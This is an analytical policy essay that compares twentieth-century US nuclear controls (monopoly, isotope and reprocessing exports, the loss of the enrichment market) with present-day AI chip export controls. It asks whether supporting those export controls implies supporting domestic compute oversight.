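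Luce also saw that the monopoly might do harm. She asked members to imagine that Americans had discovered electricity in 1776 and first used it to kill a regiment of British soldiers. A frightened Congress might then have made electricity a government monopoly, and the country might have grown up socialist. She therefore wanted the law to expire after a reasonable time if the House could not remove its most socialistic parts. When another member discussed the comparison, Luce conceded that it was partly flawed, because electricity had never had anything like the destructive power of the atom. She accepted a monopoly because atomic energy was mainly a weapon for the time being, and she said she would have fought the bill in a peaceful world.

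Members who thought the bill too weak on security mostly wanted the army to stay in charge. John Rankin of Mississippi, the senior Democrat on the Committee on Un-American Activities, wanted to leave the bomb with the military for five years. J. Parnell Thomas, a New Jersey Republican on the same committee, said the bill might be the most dangerous Congress had ever seen. He read out a report by the committee's lawyer that accused scientists at Oak Ridge of working for world government and writing to people abroad. Andrew May of Kentucky, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, wanted to keep the secret of the bomb until nations agreed to outlaw it. All three wanted tight secrecy towards other countries, and none suggested handing the plants to private owners.

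Other members objected to the bill in defense of private enterprise. Forest Harness, an Indiana Republican, said it would surrender the people's sovereignty to a commission of five. Dewey Short of Missouri called part of it state socialism, though he admitted he did not know how he would vote. Fritz Lanham, a Texas Democrat on the Patents Committee, attacked the section that abolished some patents and forced the owners of others to license them. He warned that such strict domestic control could damage security, because inventors who expected this treatment at home might sell their discoveries to foreign agents.

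Lanham also proposed narrowing the whole system. Under his changes, the law would have lapsed after three years, and several licensing rules would have applied only to activities that endangered national health or safety. The House accepted his patent amendment, but negotiators from the two chambers restored most of the Senate's version, and the final Act had no expiry date.

Harness said that the President's wartime powers had kept atomic energy secure so far and would be enough until a formal peace. Even he did not propose a free market in uranium, and sending the bill back to committee would in practice have left everything with the army. None of these speakers wanted private companies to control fissile material while the government controlled only exports, which would have been the nuclear equivalent of restricting chip exports and leaving domestic chips unregulated.

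The heads of the armed forces supported the Senate bill. Representative Melvin Price, an Illinois Democrat, listed Secretary of War Robert Patterson, Navy Secretary James Forrestal, General Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz among those who had approved it. Thomas replied that they were complying with a directive President Truman had sent them in January. His point weakens their public testimony as evidence of what they believed. But Patterson gave his own reason for preferring the Senate bill: unlike the May-Johnson bill, it created a formal committee to keep the army and navy informed. Forrestal, perhaps the cabinet member most alarmed about Soviet intentions, also wrote to congratulate McMahon on the balance he had struck.

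The Senate had passed the bill unanimously, and the House passed its amended version by 265 votes to 79. Time reported that the House wanted one military member on the commission, but the senators, led by Vandenberg, insisted on five civilians and won. In return, the final Act reserved the post of director of military application for an officer of the armed forces.

Hawks therefore helped build the control system in 1946. The War Department produced the first bill, Vandenberg shaped the second, and the members of Congress most afraid of Soviet spies wanted even tighter government control. But many supporters of the Act had different aims. David Lilienthal, who became the AEC's first chairman, had helped write a plan to put dangerous nuclear work everywhere under an international authority. For him, a national monopoly could be a step towards sharing control with other countries, which was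 what Thomas feared.

### Isotopes for Norway

The hawks' next big dispute with the AEC was about exports. The agency's reactors produced radioisotopes, radioactive forms of ordinary elements that doctors use in treatment and scientists use to trace chemical and physical processes. The AEC began selling them abroad in 1947. Lewis Strauss, a former banker and navy rear admiral, voted against the sales. He was the commissioner most concerned with security, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Ten*, which draws on the official AEC history.

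Some scientists thought the AEC was too timid. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the second volume of that history, describes an angry letter that the physicist Louis Ridenour sent to Lilienthal in 1948. Ridenour, who had pressed for isotope exports the year before, blamed the agency's failings on its fear of upsetting "ultraconservative members of the Congress or of the armed forces".

The quarrel became public in 1949, when Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, an Iowa Republican, accused Lilienthal's AEC of "incredible mismanagement". One of his examples was a shipment to the Norwegian military. According to *Radioactive Isotopes*, a 1951 news report from the American Institute of Physics, the AEC had sent one millicurie of iron-59, dissolved in about a teaspoonful of liquid. The Norwegians wanted it to study how iron moves through steel at high temperatures. Hickenlooper said the shipment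 could endanger national security because such work might help a country develop jet engines.

Hickenlooper and Strauss also argued that Section 10 of the 1946 Act, which barred the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy, covered isotopes. Hickenlooper reasoned that the Act defined atomic energy as energy released by nuclear changes, that energy and matter are equivalent, and that isotopes were therefore atomic energy. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos, told the Joint Committee that by this definition coal, oil and people were atomic energy too. He also ranked isotopes between electronic devices and vitamins in importance. Strauss did not forget the ridicule, and five years later he led the effort that ended Oppenheimer's security clearance.

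In October 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, a majority of the Joint Committee sided with the AEC. The majority pointed out that foreign buyers could use the isotopes only for pure science, biology and medicine, so a ban on sharing industrial information did not apply. In July 1951 the AEC also allowed industrial research and raised the number of isotopes for export from 26 to 99. By then it had made more than a thousand foreign shipments. Buyers had to report their results and help qualified scientists of any nationality to exchange visits. According to AIP, neither the Soviet Union nor its satellites had shown any interest in buying on those terms.

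Norway's plan to build a nuclear reactor gave the hawks a better reason to worry than the iron did. In the State Department's *Memorandum by the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Secretary of Defense*, the heads of the armed forces considered whether Britain should be free to process uranium for Norway, and noted that Norway might ask France if Britain refused.

On isotopes, Strauss and Hickenlooper came close to the position of a modern China hawk who wants strict export controls and few domestic rules. American hospitals, universities and companies could already get the same isotopes, and the two men objected to sending them abroad. But nobody could make a bomb from iron-59, and when the material was uranium, Hickenlooper was strict at home too. In the same hearings, he attacked the AEC because a laboratory near Chicago had lost a bottle of enriched uranium, although staff had by then recovered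 most of the uranium.

### The same people loosen both controls

In 1954 Hickenlooper sponsored the Senate version of the Cole-Hickenlooper bill, which ended the government monopoly. Sterling Cole, a New York Republican who chaired the Joint Committee, sponsored it in the House. Strauss, whom Eisenhower had made chairman of the AEC, supported it. Hickenlooper and Strauss had earlier opposed exporting a small amount of radioactive iron, but they now wanted to sell reactors abroad.

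Circumstances had changed more than the hawks' view of the Soviet Union. The American monopoly was over, and in August 1953 the Soviet Union had tested a device that drew part of its power from fusion. An embargo now mainly stopped the United States from using nuclear technology to win friends. Commissioner Murray feared the same thing when he warned of a "nuclear power race." The Idaho National Laboratory, in a history of its own work, says Atoms for Peace became a banner for nuclear commerce.

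Cole and Hickenlooper also believed that private companies would develop nuclear power better than a government agency. They did not present this as a retreat from security. In its first report after Eisenhower signed the bill, the Atomic Energy Commission said its paramount objective was still to contribute as much as possible to the common defence. The sponsors replaced a ban on private activity, both at home and abroad, with conditional permission. They kept government ownership of fissile material and the secrecy rules, and required a licence for every reactor.

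The strongest demands for more federal control at home came from Democrats who wanted cheap public electricity. Price and his California colleague Chet Holifield, both members of the Joint Committee, argued that taxpayers had paid for atomic energy and that the bill would hand it to a few large companies. Senators who supported public power held up the bill for two weeks in July 1954. The House passed it by 231 to 154 and the Senate by 57 to 28. Holifield had been an early supporter of the hydrogen bomb, but he wanted federal power stations for economic reasons. By 1954, then, fear of the Soviet Union no longer pushed members of Congress towards government ownership.

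### Wohlstetter and plutonium fuel

India's nuclear test in 1974 reopened the question of whether American companies should use plutonium as fuel at home. The industry expected to reprocess used fuel and put the plutonium back into reactors, and it hoped eventually to build breeder reactors that would run on it. If the United States did this, other countries would probably follow, and each would accumulate material it could use in bombs.

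Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician and security hawk, made the best-known case against plutonium fuel. He had become famous at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the air force, by warning in the 1950s that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy American bombers on the ground. In the 1970s he accused American intelligence of underestimating Soviet missile programmes. Fred Iklé, another RAND strategist and security hawk, ran the government's arms control agency, which paid for Wohlstetter's study of the spread of nuclear weapons.

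Wohlstetter set out his argument for a wider audience in a 1976 article, "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules". He argued that inspections are useful only if they give other governments time to act. A country whose only plutonium is in spent reactor fuel must first extract it, which takes time and may be hard to hide. A country that already has separated plutonium only has to build the weapon, so it could come very close to a bomb under inspection without breaking any promise until the last moment. The IAEA now estimates that turning plutonium metal into bomb parts would take seven to ten days, compared with one to three months if the plutonium were still in spent fuel.

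A reprocessing plant near Barnwell, South Carolina, could handle 1,500 tonnes of used fuel a year. Used fuel is about 1 per cent plutonium, so the plant could have separated about 15 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA's planning figure for one bomb is 8 kilograms, so 15 tonnes would be enough for nearly 1,900. An accounting error of 1 per cent would be 150 kilograms, enough for almost 19 bombs.

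The rest of Wohlstetter's case was that fresh uranium was cheaper than recycled plutonium, so countries would lose little by waiting. This argument linked foreign and domestic policy, because American diplomats could hardly tell South Korea or Pakistan that plutonium fuel was dangerous and unprofitable while American utilities were preparing to use it.

### Ford, Carter and Barnwell

President Gerald Ford accepted much of this reasoning on 28 October 1976, five days before an election in which his opponent, Jimmy Carter, had made the spread of nuclear weapons an issue. Ford said the United States would no longer treat reprocessing as necessary and inevitable, and that it should not go ahead at home unless there was good reason to think the world could control the risks. He also asked all countries to stop exporting reprocessing and enrichment technology for at least three years. He said stopping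 the spread of weapons had to come before economic interests.

Carter won the election and went further in April 1977. He deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely and said the Barnwell plant would get neither federal encouragement nor federal money. He kept the embargo on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology. He did not ask Britain, France, West Germany or Japan to close their plants, because, he said, they had less energy of their own. In December, at Carter's request, the NRC ended its proceedings on whether to license plutonium fuel, although no law had changed and the NRC had not found the fuel unsafe.

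The owners of Barnwell, who included Allied Chemical, Gulf Oil and Shell, had already spent about $250 million and built most of the plant under a construction permit. As in the Fermi 1 case, the permit did not guarantee them an operating licence. Justice Douglas had feared that a regulator would never say no once a company had invested millions. The government did say no at Barnwell, but only because a president intervened for a foreign policy reason.

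The business was already struggling before Carter acted. Barnwell still needed expensive facilities to turn its liquid plutonium into a solid and to treat its waste, and the owners had been asking for federal help to pay for them. A plant at West Valley, New York, had closed in 1972 after six years. General Electric had finished another in Illinois but never managed to open it. Congress paid for research at Barnwell until 1983, when the plant closed. The owners sued for compensation, and in 1988 a federal appeals court ruled that the government had not taken their property.

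### Whether restraint helped rivals

Opponents of the policy said the United States was giving up a technology that its competitors would keep. The nuclear industry made this argument, but so did Senator Frank Church of Idaho, a Democrat and leading critic of the Vietnam War. He thought a country that withdrew from plutonium technology would lose influence over how others used it.

They turned out to be partly right. France and Britain expanded their reprocessing plants and sold the service to Japan and West Germany. Carter had to let Japan start up its new plant in 1977 because the Japanese government would not give it up. An international study he had sponsored ended in 1980 without endorsing his view of plutonium.

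Exports of reprocessing technology did become much rarer. In December 1976 France announced that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, and West Germany followed in June 1977. France later withdrew from a contract to build one in Pakistan. But in January 1976, months before Ford's statement, South Korea had already dropped its plan to buy a French plant because of direct American pressure, so it is hard to tell how much the example set at Barnwell added to threats and persuasion. The example probably made American diplomats less open to charges of hypocrisy, but there is little sign that any government with a serious reprocessing programme gave it up because the Americans had.

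Ronald Reagan was as hostile to the Soviet Union as Wohlstetter but came to the opposite conclusion about plutonium. During the 1980 campaign he said of the spread of nuclear weapons, "I just don't think it's any of our business." As president, in July 1981, he still kept restrictions on sensitive exports to countries that might build weapons, but said the United States would not hinder reprocessing by allies with advanced nuclear industries. That October he lifted the ban on commercial reprocessing at home.

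Reagan wanted private companies to pay to complete Barnwell, but none came forward. Uranium was cheap, utilities were ordering no reactors, and a later president could reverse the policy. Wohlstetter's economic judgement proved more accurate than the industry's. Reagan broke with Carter on plutonium but not with the hawks who had opposed its use. Iklé became a senior official in his Defense Department, and in 1985 Reagan gave Wohlstetter the Presidential Medal of Freedom.

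### How far the claim holds

| Person and date | Policy at home | Policy abroad | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves, 1945–46 | Government monopoly with a strong military role | Secrecy | Secrecy and weapons |
| Vandenberg, 1946 | Civilian monopoly with military advice | No sharing without inspections | Secrecy and defence |
| Luce, 1946 | Monopoly, preferably temporary | American lead until international control | Weapons |
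| Rankin and Thomas, 1946 | Army control | Secrecy | Fear of spies |
| Strauss and Hickenlooper, 1949 | Isotopes available, fissile material under monopoly | No isotope exports | Possible military use |
| Strauss and Hickenlooper, 1954 | Licensed private reactors | Licensed exports | Influence abroad and private industry |
| Wohlstetter, 1976 | No plutonium fuel | No plutonium fuel | Warning time and example |
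| Reagan, 1981 | Private reprocessing allowed | Allowed for advanced allies, restricted elsewhere | Energy and alliances |

Security hawks backed both domestic and export controls on fissile material in 1946. They did so again in 1954 if licensing counts as control, since Strauss and Hickenlooper loosened the rules without proposing to abolish either kind. They did not back both for isotopes, and on plutonium fuel Wohlstetter did but Reagan did not. Hawks supported domestic control when they thought that material or knowledge inside the country could reach an enemy, or that American practice would influence other countries. When neither seemed likely, they were as willing as anyone else to leave business alone.

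Support for a monopoly is also weak evidence of support for safety regulation. In the 1946 debate, safety came up mainly when members such as Lanham wanted to limit federal power to cases of real danger. By the time private companies owned reactors and safety rules mattered, Strauss was planning to attend the ground-breaking for Fermi 1 before his agency had approved it. He had favoured strict secrecy throughout his career but showed no similar enthusiasm for strict regulation.

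Murray and Edward Teller are better examples of hawks who cared about safety. Murray voted against the Fermi 1 permit. Teller, the physicist who campaigned hardest for the hydrogen bomb, chaired the AEC's first reactor safety committee from 1947. The committee wanted large empty areas around reactors, and its caution annoyed engineers. Yet in 1953 Teller told Congress that the dangers left after reasonable precautions should not hold up nuclear power. He also thought the government kept far too many scientific secrets. Teller and Strauss agreed about the Soviet Union, but Teller wanted firm safety rules and less secrecy, almost the reverse of what Strauss wanted.

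## Commercial interests and the loss of foreign markets

When Congress took over atomic energy in 1946, hardly any company lost business, because nobody was selling nuclear power. The companies that entered the industry after 1954 needed federal fuel, research and accident insurance, which gave them reason to accept federal licences. AI companies built a very profitable industry without that help. Some of them argue that export controls drive foreign customers to competitors. The nearest nuclear precedent for such a loss is the American enrichment business, which lost most of its foreign market in about ten years.

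### The bargain over reactors

In 1953 companies told the Joint Committee that they could make little progress unless the government relaxed its secrecy rules. The 1954 Act gave them much of the technical information they wanted, and makers of reactor parts hoped to sell abroad as well as at home. Few expected to make money soon. Walker and Wellock quote a 1957 management symposium that saw no prospect of quick profits for perhaps a decade. In 1962 the United States had only 14 power reactors running or under construction, and they were still far from competitive with ordinary power stations.

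Companies also worried about the cost of accidents. Private insurers already offered reactor owners more cover than any other American industry could get, but a serious accident might cost far more than they would cover. General Electric and others pressed Congress for federal insurance. The chairman of Consolidated Edison said his company would build its Indian Point plant near New York but would not load the fuel until the insurance question was settled.

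The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added federal cover and capped victims' total claims at $560 million, unless Congress later voted more. The AEC had opposed a fixed limit because nobody could reliably estimate the damage. A study by its Brookhaven laboratory that year estimated worst-case property damage at $7 billion, more than twelve times the limit. Senator Anderson set the federal share at $500 million, rather arbitrarily, because he did not want to write the industry a "blank check".

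The federal cover was cheap. Owners paid $30 a year for each thousand kilowatts of heat a reactor could produce, so cover for a large reactor producing three million kilowatts cost $90,000 a year. Representative Holifield opposed the plan in 1956 as an uneconomic subsidy, but defended it as chairman of the Joint Committee in the 1960s. Congress later replaced the federal money with an industry pool. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, owners may now have to contribute up to $158 million per reactor after an accident anywhere in the country, or about $15 billion across the 95 reactors in the pool.

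The industry accepted both the money in the insurance bill and the licensing reforms that Anderson had attached to it. It had little choice, because a utility that rejected the AEC's terms could not get enriched fuel or disaster coverage from anyone else.

Congress has less to bargain with in AI than it had in nuclear power. Some American insurers asked regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI risks from business policies, but no large developer has stopped work for lack of insurance. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a bill the same year that slightly resembles Price-Anderson. It would protect developers from certain lawsuits if they published details of how their models work. Many AI companies also want a federal law that overrides state rules, and Congress could offer one in exchange for licensing. But a company could refuse the exchange and keep training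 models, whereas a utility could not run its reactor without the AEC's uranium.

### What AI companies have at stake

Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and made a net profit of $65.3 billion. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of the revenue. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, attributes $60.1 billion of that to the largest cloud and internet companies and the rest to smaller cloud companies, industry and other businesses.

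The buyers are spending on the same scale. Early in 2026, Amazon forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, Google's parent Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. The forecasts total roughly $500 billion, much of it for AI, although Amazon's figure also includes its warehouses.

Nvidia now sells very little to China. Roll Call reported that H200 sales there made up less than 1 per cent of the company's data-centre revenue in its second quarter, which means less than $1 billion. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter without selling any data-centre processors to China, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

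Potential sales of AI chips to China are much larger than actual sales. In 2025 Jensen Huang put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. Nvidia's data-centre business now sells at a rate of about $430 billion a year, so winning that whole market would add about 12 per cent. As long as other customers will take every chip Nvidia can get made, a ban on sales to China mainly changes who receives the chips. The ban would hurt Nvidia more if demand elsewhere weakened, because Nvidia has committed to pay its suppliers $390 billion and would need buyers for what they produce.

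Domestic rules could affect far more of Nvidia's revenue than export controls do. If a licensing law led the largest cloud companies to put off three months of orders, the delayed sales would total about $60 billion, more than Huang's estimate for a whole year in China. Nvidia would probably recover most of that later or from other customers. Still, a chip company has at least as much reason to oppose strict licensing of American data centres as export controls.

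### The enrichment orders of 1974

In 1973 the AEC, which still had almost no competitors in enrichment, predicted that American nuclear plants would have a capacity of 1.2 million megawatts by 2000. The actual figure was about 98,000. The AEC thought it might need as many as eleven more enrichment plants, but it wanted private companies to build them.

The AEC therefore changed its contracts. Customers now had to order eight years before they needed their first fuel and, once they had bought a reactor, specify their needs ten years ahead. It also withdrew its promise to keep the price below a ceiling. Anyone who needed a first load of fuel before the middle of 1982 had to sign by the middle of 1974. In *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program*, Montange (1986) calls the new terms a "debilitating blunder". Fuel is a small part of the cost of a nuclear plant, but the plant cannot run without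 it, so utilities rushed to order for every reactor they might build.

By the end of June, customers had asked for enough enrichment to supply 257,000 megawatts, on top of the 107,000 already under contract. Even after a planned expansion, the AEC's three plants could supply only 323,000 megawatts. The AEC stopped taking new orders, and its successors did not resume taking them until 1978.

The government gave some of the last enrichment capacity to countries it wanted to please. In June 1974 the AEC signed provisional contracts for one reactor in Egypt, one in Israel and two in Iran to honour recent presidential promises, according to the General Accounting Office report *Allocation of Uranium Enrichment Services to Fuel Foreign and Domestic Nuclear Reactors*. Some other customers received contracts that depended on American approval of plutonium fuel, which would have reduced the need for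 enriched uranium. The NRC ended its proceedings on plutonium fuel in 1977, so those customers were free to leave their contracts.

President Ford's advisers saw the danger of losing foreign markets. A White House memorandum in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library urged an early commitment to new enrichment capacity so that buyers would see the United States as a reliable supplier. It also called for private companies to break the government's monopoly. A group led by the engineering company Bechtel planned an enrichment plant costing nearly $3 billion, according to the State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*. Congress rejected a bill to support private enrichment, and the group never built the plant.

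Much of the shortage existed only in utilities' orders. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Proposed Briefing by DOE & Euratom Representatives on Export Matters* (1979), a meeting transcript, Commissioner Victor Gilinsky asks whether it had been clear that utilities could never take the fuel as fast as they had ordered it. William Voigt, who ran the Energy Department's enrichment business, agrees that it had. Five years later, the department expected to produce 12 million separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment, at plants that could make 27 million.

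### Why foreign customers left

The US share of the foreign market for uranium enrichment services outside the communist bloc fell from 100 per cent in the mid-1970s to about 35 per cent in 1984, according to GAO's *Information on DOE's Costing and Pricing of Uranium Enrichment Services* (1984). GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980) shows that American reactor makers had also lost foreign market share.

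| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| US share of the foreign enrichment market | 100% in the mid-1970s | About 35% in 1984 |
| US share of reactor exports outside the communist bloc | 86% in 1970–73 | Under 50% in 1974–79 |
| US enrichment price per unit, compared with European prices | $20 to $30 lower in 1979 | About $22 to $50 higher in 1984 |

The closure of 1974 also shut out American utilities, so it was not an export control. Montange believes it prompted foreign governments to build their own plants, which is partly true, but the Europeans had already begun. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together, and their company became Urenco. France formed a second group, Eurodif, with several partners in 1973. Bodde (1985), an official of the Congressional Budget Office, told Congress that many countries had invested in enrichment to control their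 own energy supplies and promote their own industries. The American closure gave them another argument for doing so and brought their new plants customers.

The best evidence against export policy comes from West Germany. In a letter to the NRC, the Department of Energy (1979) reported that a German utility had ended its contract for the Philippsburg-2 reactor because it no longer felt sure of American supplies. The utility's main worry was that the Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 had made the timing of export licences uncertain. It had no complaint about quality or the production schedule. Soon after the Act became law, the United States had held up some fuel for the European Community for three or four months, until the Community agreed to negotiate new terms.

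Price cannot explain that decision, because American enrichment cost $88.65 a unit in July 1979, $20 to $30 less than in Europe. A large reactor uses roughly 100,000 units a year, so switching would cost a German utility an extra $2 million to $3 million annually, a modest premium for avoiding a shutdown. But Voigt also admitted that the German government had pressed its utilities to buy from Urenco, so they might have left even if licences had been quick and certain.

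The contracts lost in that first year were worth about $1 billion. According to the department's letter, four of the German and Spanish contracts were lost because the owners had cancelled or delayed their reactor projects, so export rules can account for only part of the sum. By 1984 the total had reached $5 billion, which is about $16 billion in today's prices, or two weeks of Nvidia's data-centre sales. GAO found that about 70 per cent of the loss came from customers who moved to foreign suppliers, and nearly 30 per cent from customers who bought surplus fuel that other utilities were reselling cheaply.

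By then the American price was the highest in the world. The government had agreed to pay for electricity it no longer needed, and it was spending billions on a new plant. A strong dollar raised the price further for foreign buyers. Eighteen of the 20 cancelled contracts belonged to customers in West Germany, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The other two were for Seabrook, the troubled nuclear plant in New Hampshire.

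Officials expected the United States to lose most of the foreign market even before the 1978 Act tightened export rules. In 1977 GAO reported that the federal energy agency expected the country to win only about 35 per cent of that market, and its share in 1984 was almost exactly that. The comparison is only a rough test of how much the Act mattered, because the agency's forecasts of demand were so bad that this one may have been right by luck.

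GAO reached a similar view on reactors. It found little evidence that the Act itself had reduced American companies' export sales, though it could not measure the effect. The companies had lost orders in Brazil and Iran between 1975 and 1977 partly because of earlier policies. West Germany, unlike the United States, was willing to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology along with its reactors. Brazil also had reason to doubt that it could get American fuel after the 1974 closure, so both export policy and limited capacity encouraged it to buy elsewhere.

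Europe's wish for its own plants and the American failure to add capacity probably explain most of the decline. Export rules drove some German customers away sooner, and high prices caused much of the loss in the 1980s. Foreign buyers also seem to have minded uncertainty about export conditions as much as the conditions themselves. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in 1979 that Europeans saw American requirements as "erratic, disruptive and restrictive". The Energy Department wanted to offer customers five-year export licences, so that they could rely on a licence still being valid when their next load of fuel was due.

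### Nvidia's argument about self-reliance

Huang makes a similar argument about chips. If Chinese developers cannot buy from Nvidia, they must buy from Huawei and other Chinese companies. Their purchases fund better Chinese chips, and their engineers adapt software to run on them. In time those chips become good enough to sell abroad, and the United States loses the revenue and its influence over Chinese AI. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* cites Huang's view that a ban would surrender the market to Chinese products that can already do much of what Nvidia's do.

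The history of enrichment supports part of this. Buyers who doubted the reliability of American supplies were willing to pay more for fuel from elsewhere. American policy on chips has been at least as erratic as its policy on enrichment was, as the sudden licence requirement for the H20 showed. A Chinese company planning a data centre for the next five years would have been foolish to rely entirely on American suppliers.

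China wanted its own chip industry long before the first broad AI chip controls in 2022. It created a national investment fund for chipmaking in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its industrial policy the following year. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have preferred Nvidia, and probably made the government more determined to become self-sufficient.

The 2026 licences offer some evidence that export controls are not the main reason for Chinese self-reliance. If they were, sales of the H200 should have jumped once Washington allowed them, but Nvidia said the licences had attracted little interest. Rhodium Group describes Beijing as trying to do without American chips to strengthen its own industry, even if that hurts Chinese developers.

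Huang could fairly reply that the test came too late. After four years of controls, the Chinese government may have decided that it could never trust American suppliers again. The H200 was also an old chip, and its licences came with strict conditions. The weak sales therefore show that selling older chips now does little to keep China dependent, but not what would have happened if the United States had never imposed controls.

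China's limited capacity to make chips also weakens Huang's argument. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced Dutch lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, and they have struggled to make enough high-speed memory. If they can already sell every AI chip they produce, new customers will not raise output much until they can build better factories. Controls on chipmaking machines are meant to delay that. A government that restricted chips but let China buy the machines to make them would be much more likely to get the result Huang predicts.

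The history of enrichment is also a reason not to judge chip controls too early. Eurodif began production in 1979, about six years after it was founded, and American sales suffered most after that. Chip controls are only four years old, so a Chinese industry that still lags may yet catch up. Huang would count that as a failure of the policy. The hawks Rhodium Group describes would not necessarily agree, because they think the American lead matters most in the next few years, when AI may start to build its own successors. They would accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s in exchange for a larger lead now.

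The two cases also differ greatly in who gained from the lost sales. Foreign customers who left American suppliers in the 1970s turned mostly to suppliers in allied countries, whose plants were under safeguards. The lost sales hurt the Energy Department's finances and reduced American influence over other countries' nuclear programmes, but they did not arm the Soviet Union. If Nvidia loses customers in Asia or the Middle East to Huawei, the sales go to the rival the controls are meant to hold back. Losing markets outside China is therefore a better reason for concern than losing sales inside China, which the policy deliberately gives up.

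### Different companies, different rules

In September 2026, trade groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council wrote to Congress to oppose Senator Cotton's bill to track chips. The council's members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google. Roll Call reports that the groups warned the bill would make foreign buyers distrust American products. The Dutch government, on behalf of the lithography machine maker ASML, objected to the companion bill on chipmaking equipment.

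The scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed weakened the industry's position. Talking Points Memo reported that by late November many Republicans had joined Democrats in promising tighter controls, possibly with enough votes to override a veto. Senator Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, predicted that Elizabeth Warren, as chair of the Banking Committee, and several Republicans on the committee would pursue the companies even if Trump opposed the legislation.

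Export bans hurt chip sellers most directly but may help cloud companies, because a chip that Nvidia cannot sell to China is available for an American data centre. In 2025 Congress considered a bill that would have made chip companies offer scarce chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed it, while Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported it. Congress left the bill out of that year's defence act, but BIS put a similar condition into its January 2026 rule on H200 chips.

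Cloud companies object when the rules limit where they can build or whom they can serve. In early 2025, Microsoft asked the Trump administration to relax the Biden framework's limits on the middle group of countries, where it was building data centres. Anthropic supported the framework and wanted some of those limits tightened. The November 2026 rule was easier for American cloud companies to accept because it largely exempts their data centres in the five countries it singles out.

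Model developers have the most to lose from domestic rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After it was amended, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic then endorsed SB 53, a lighter law that California passed in 2025.

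Companies and their investors now spend heavily on elections as well. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Huang has sided with the opponents of state rules, although most of those rules would affect Nvidia, as a chip seller, only through its customers.

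Anthropic's support for chip controls also fits its commercial interests. It competes with Chinese developers, whom it accuses of copying its models, and it rents most of its computing power in a market where chips are scarce. That doesn't make its arguments about safety insincere, and it has backed domestic rules that could slow its own work. The government's use of export law also kept two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026.

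Some companies have conflicting interests. Google and Amazon both design AI chips, rent out computing power and train models. An export ban might leave more chips for Google's data centres but close a market to its cloud business, and a licensing law could delay its next model. A trade group that represents Google, Nvidia and OpenAI will find it easier to oppose new federal controls in general than to say which ones its members could accept.

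## Whether supporting chip export controls commits anyone to domestic oversight

A person who wants to keep AI chips from China only because China is a rival can consistently oppose domestic compute oversight. Someone who thinks powerful AI is dangerous whoever builds it would find that position much harder to defend. Many supporters of chip controls give both reasons. Enforcing the controls also requires some records from inside the United States, so even someone concerned only about China has reason to accept a few domestic rules.

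### The argument from precedent

People who cite the nuclear Acts against the export-only position rely on three premises, usually without spelling them out:

1. The United States restricts exports of AI chips because people can use them to make something dangerous.
2. Whatever is dangerous abroad is also dangerous at home.
3. When the United States faced such a technology in 1946 and 1954, it controlled both exports and domestic use.

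They conclude that anyone who supports chip export controls should support domestic oversight as well.

"Dangerous" can mean dangerous in anyone's hands or only in certain hands. Anthrax bacteria are dangerous in anyone's hands, so the government controls them everywhere. A 1996 law made American laboratories register before they shipped or received anthrax and similar germs, and a 2002 law extended the requirement to laboratories that merely keep them. Exporting them also requires a licence. With milling machines, the danger depends on who has them. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, illegally sold the Soviet Union machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. Congress responded by banning the company's products for three years, but it did not make American factories get a licence for similar machines, because it objected only to the Soviet navy having them.

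The argument from export controls to domestic oversight assumes that chips that are dangerous abroad are also dangerous at home. That is true if AI chips are like anthrax, but then the case for domestic oversight hardly needs the nuclear precedent. If they are like milling machines, the assumption is false and the argument fails. The nuclear precedent can't show which comparison is right, because fissile material threatened the United States both in Soviet bombs and in the hands of a thief or careless operator in Pennsylvania.

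One way to tell which danger a supporter of chip controls has in mind is to ask whether they would still worry if China became a friendly democracy. Much of the official case for the controls would no longer apply. BIS has justified its rules as a way to slow China's military modernisation. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, described a contest between the United States and China in which "the decisive factor is likely to be compute". Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told another Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important thing the United States could control if it wanted to stop the Chinese Communist Party from catching up. Neither Feith's argument nor Chhabra's implies that data centres in the United States are a threat.

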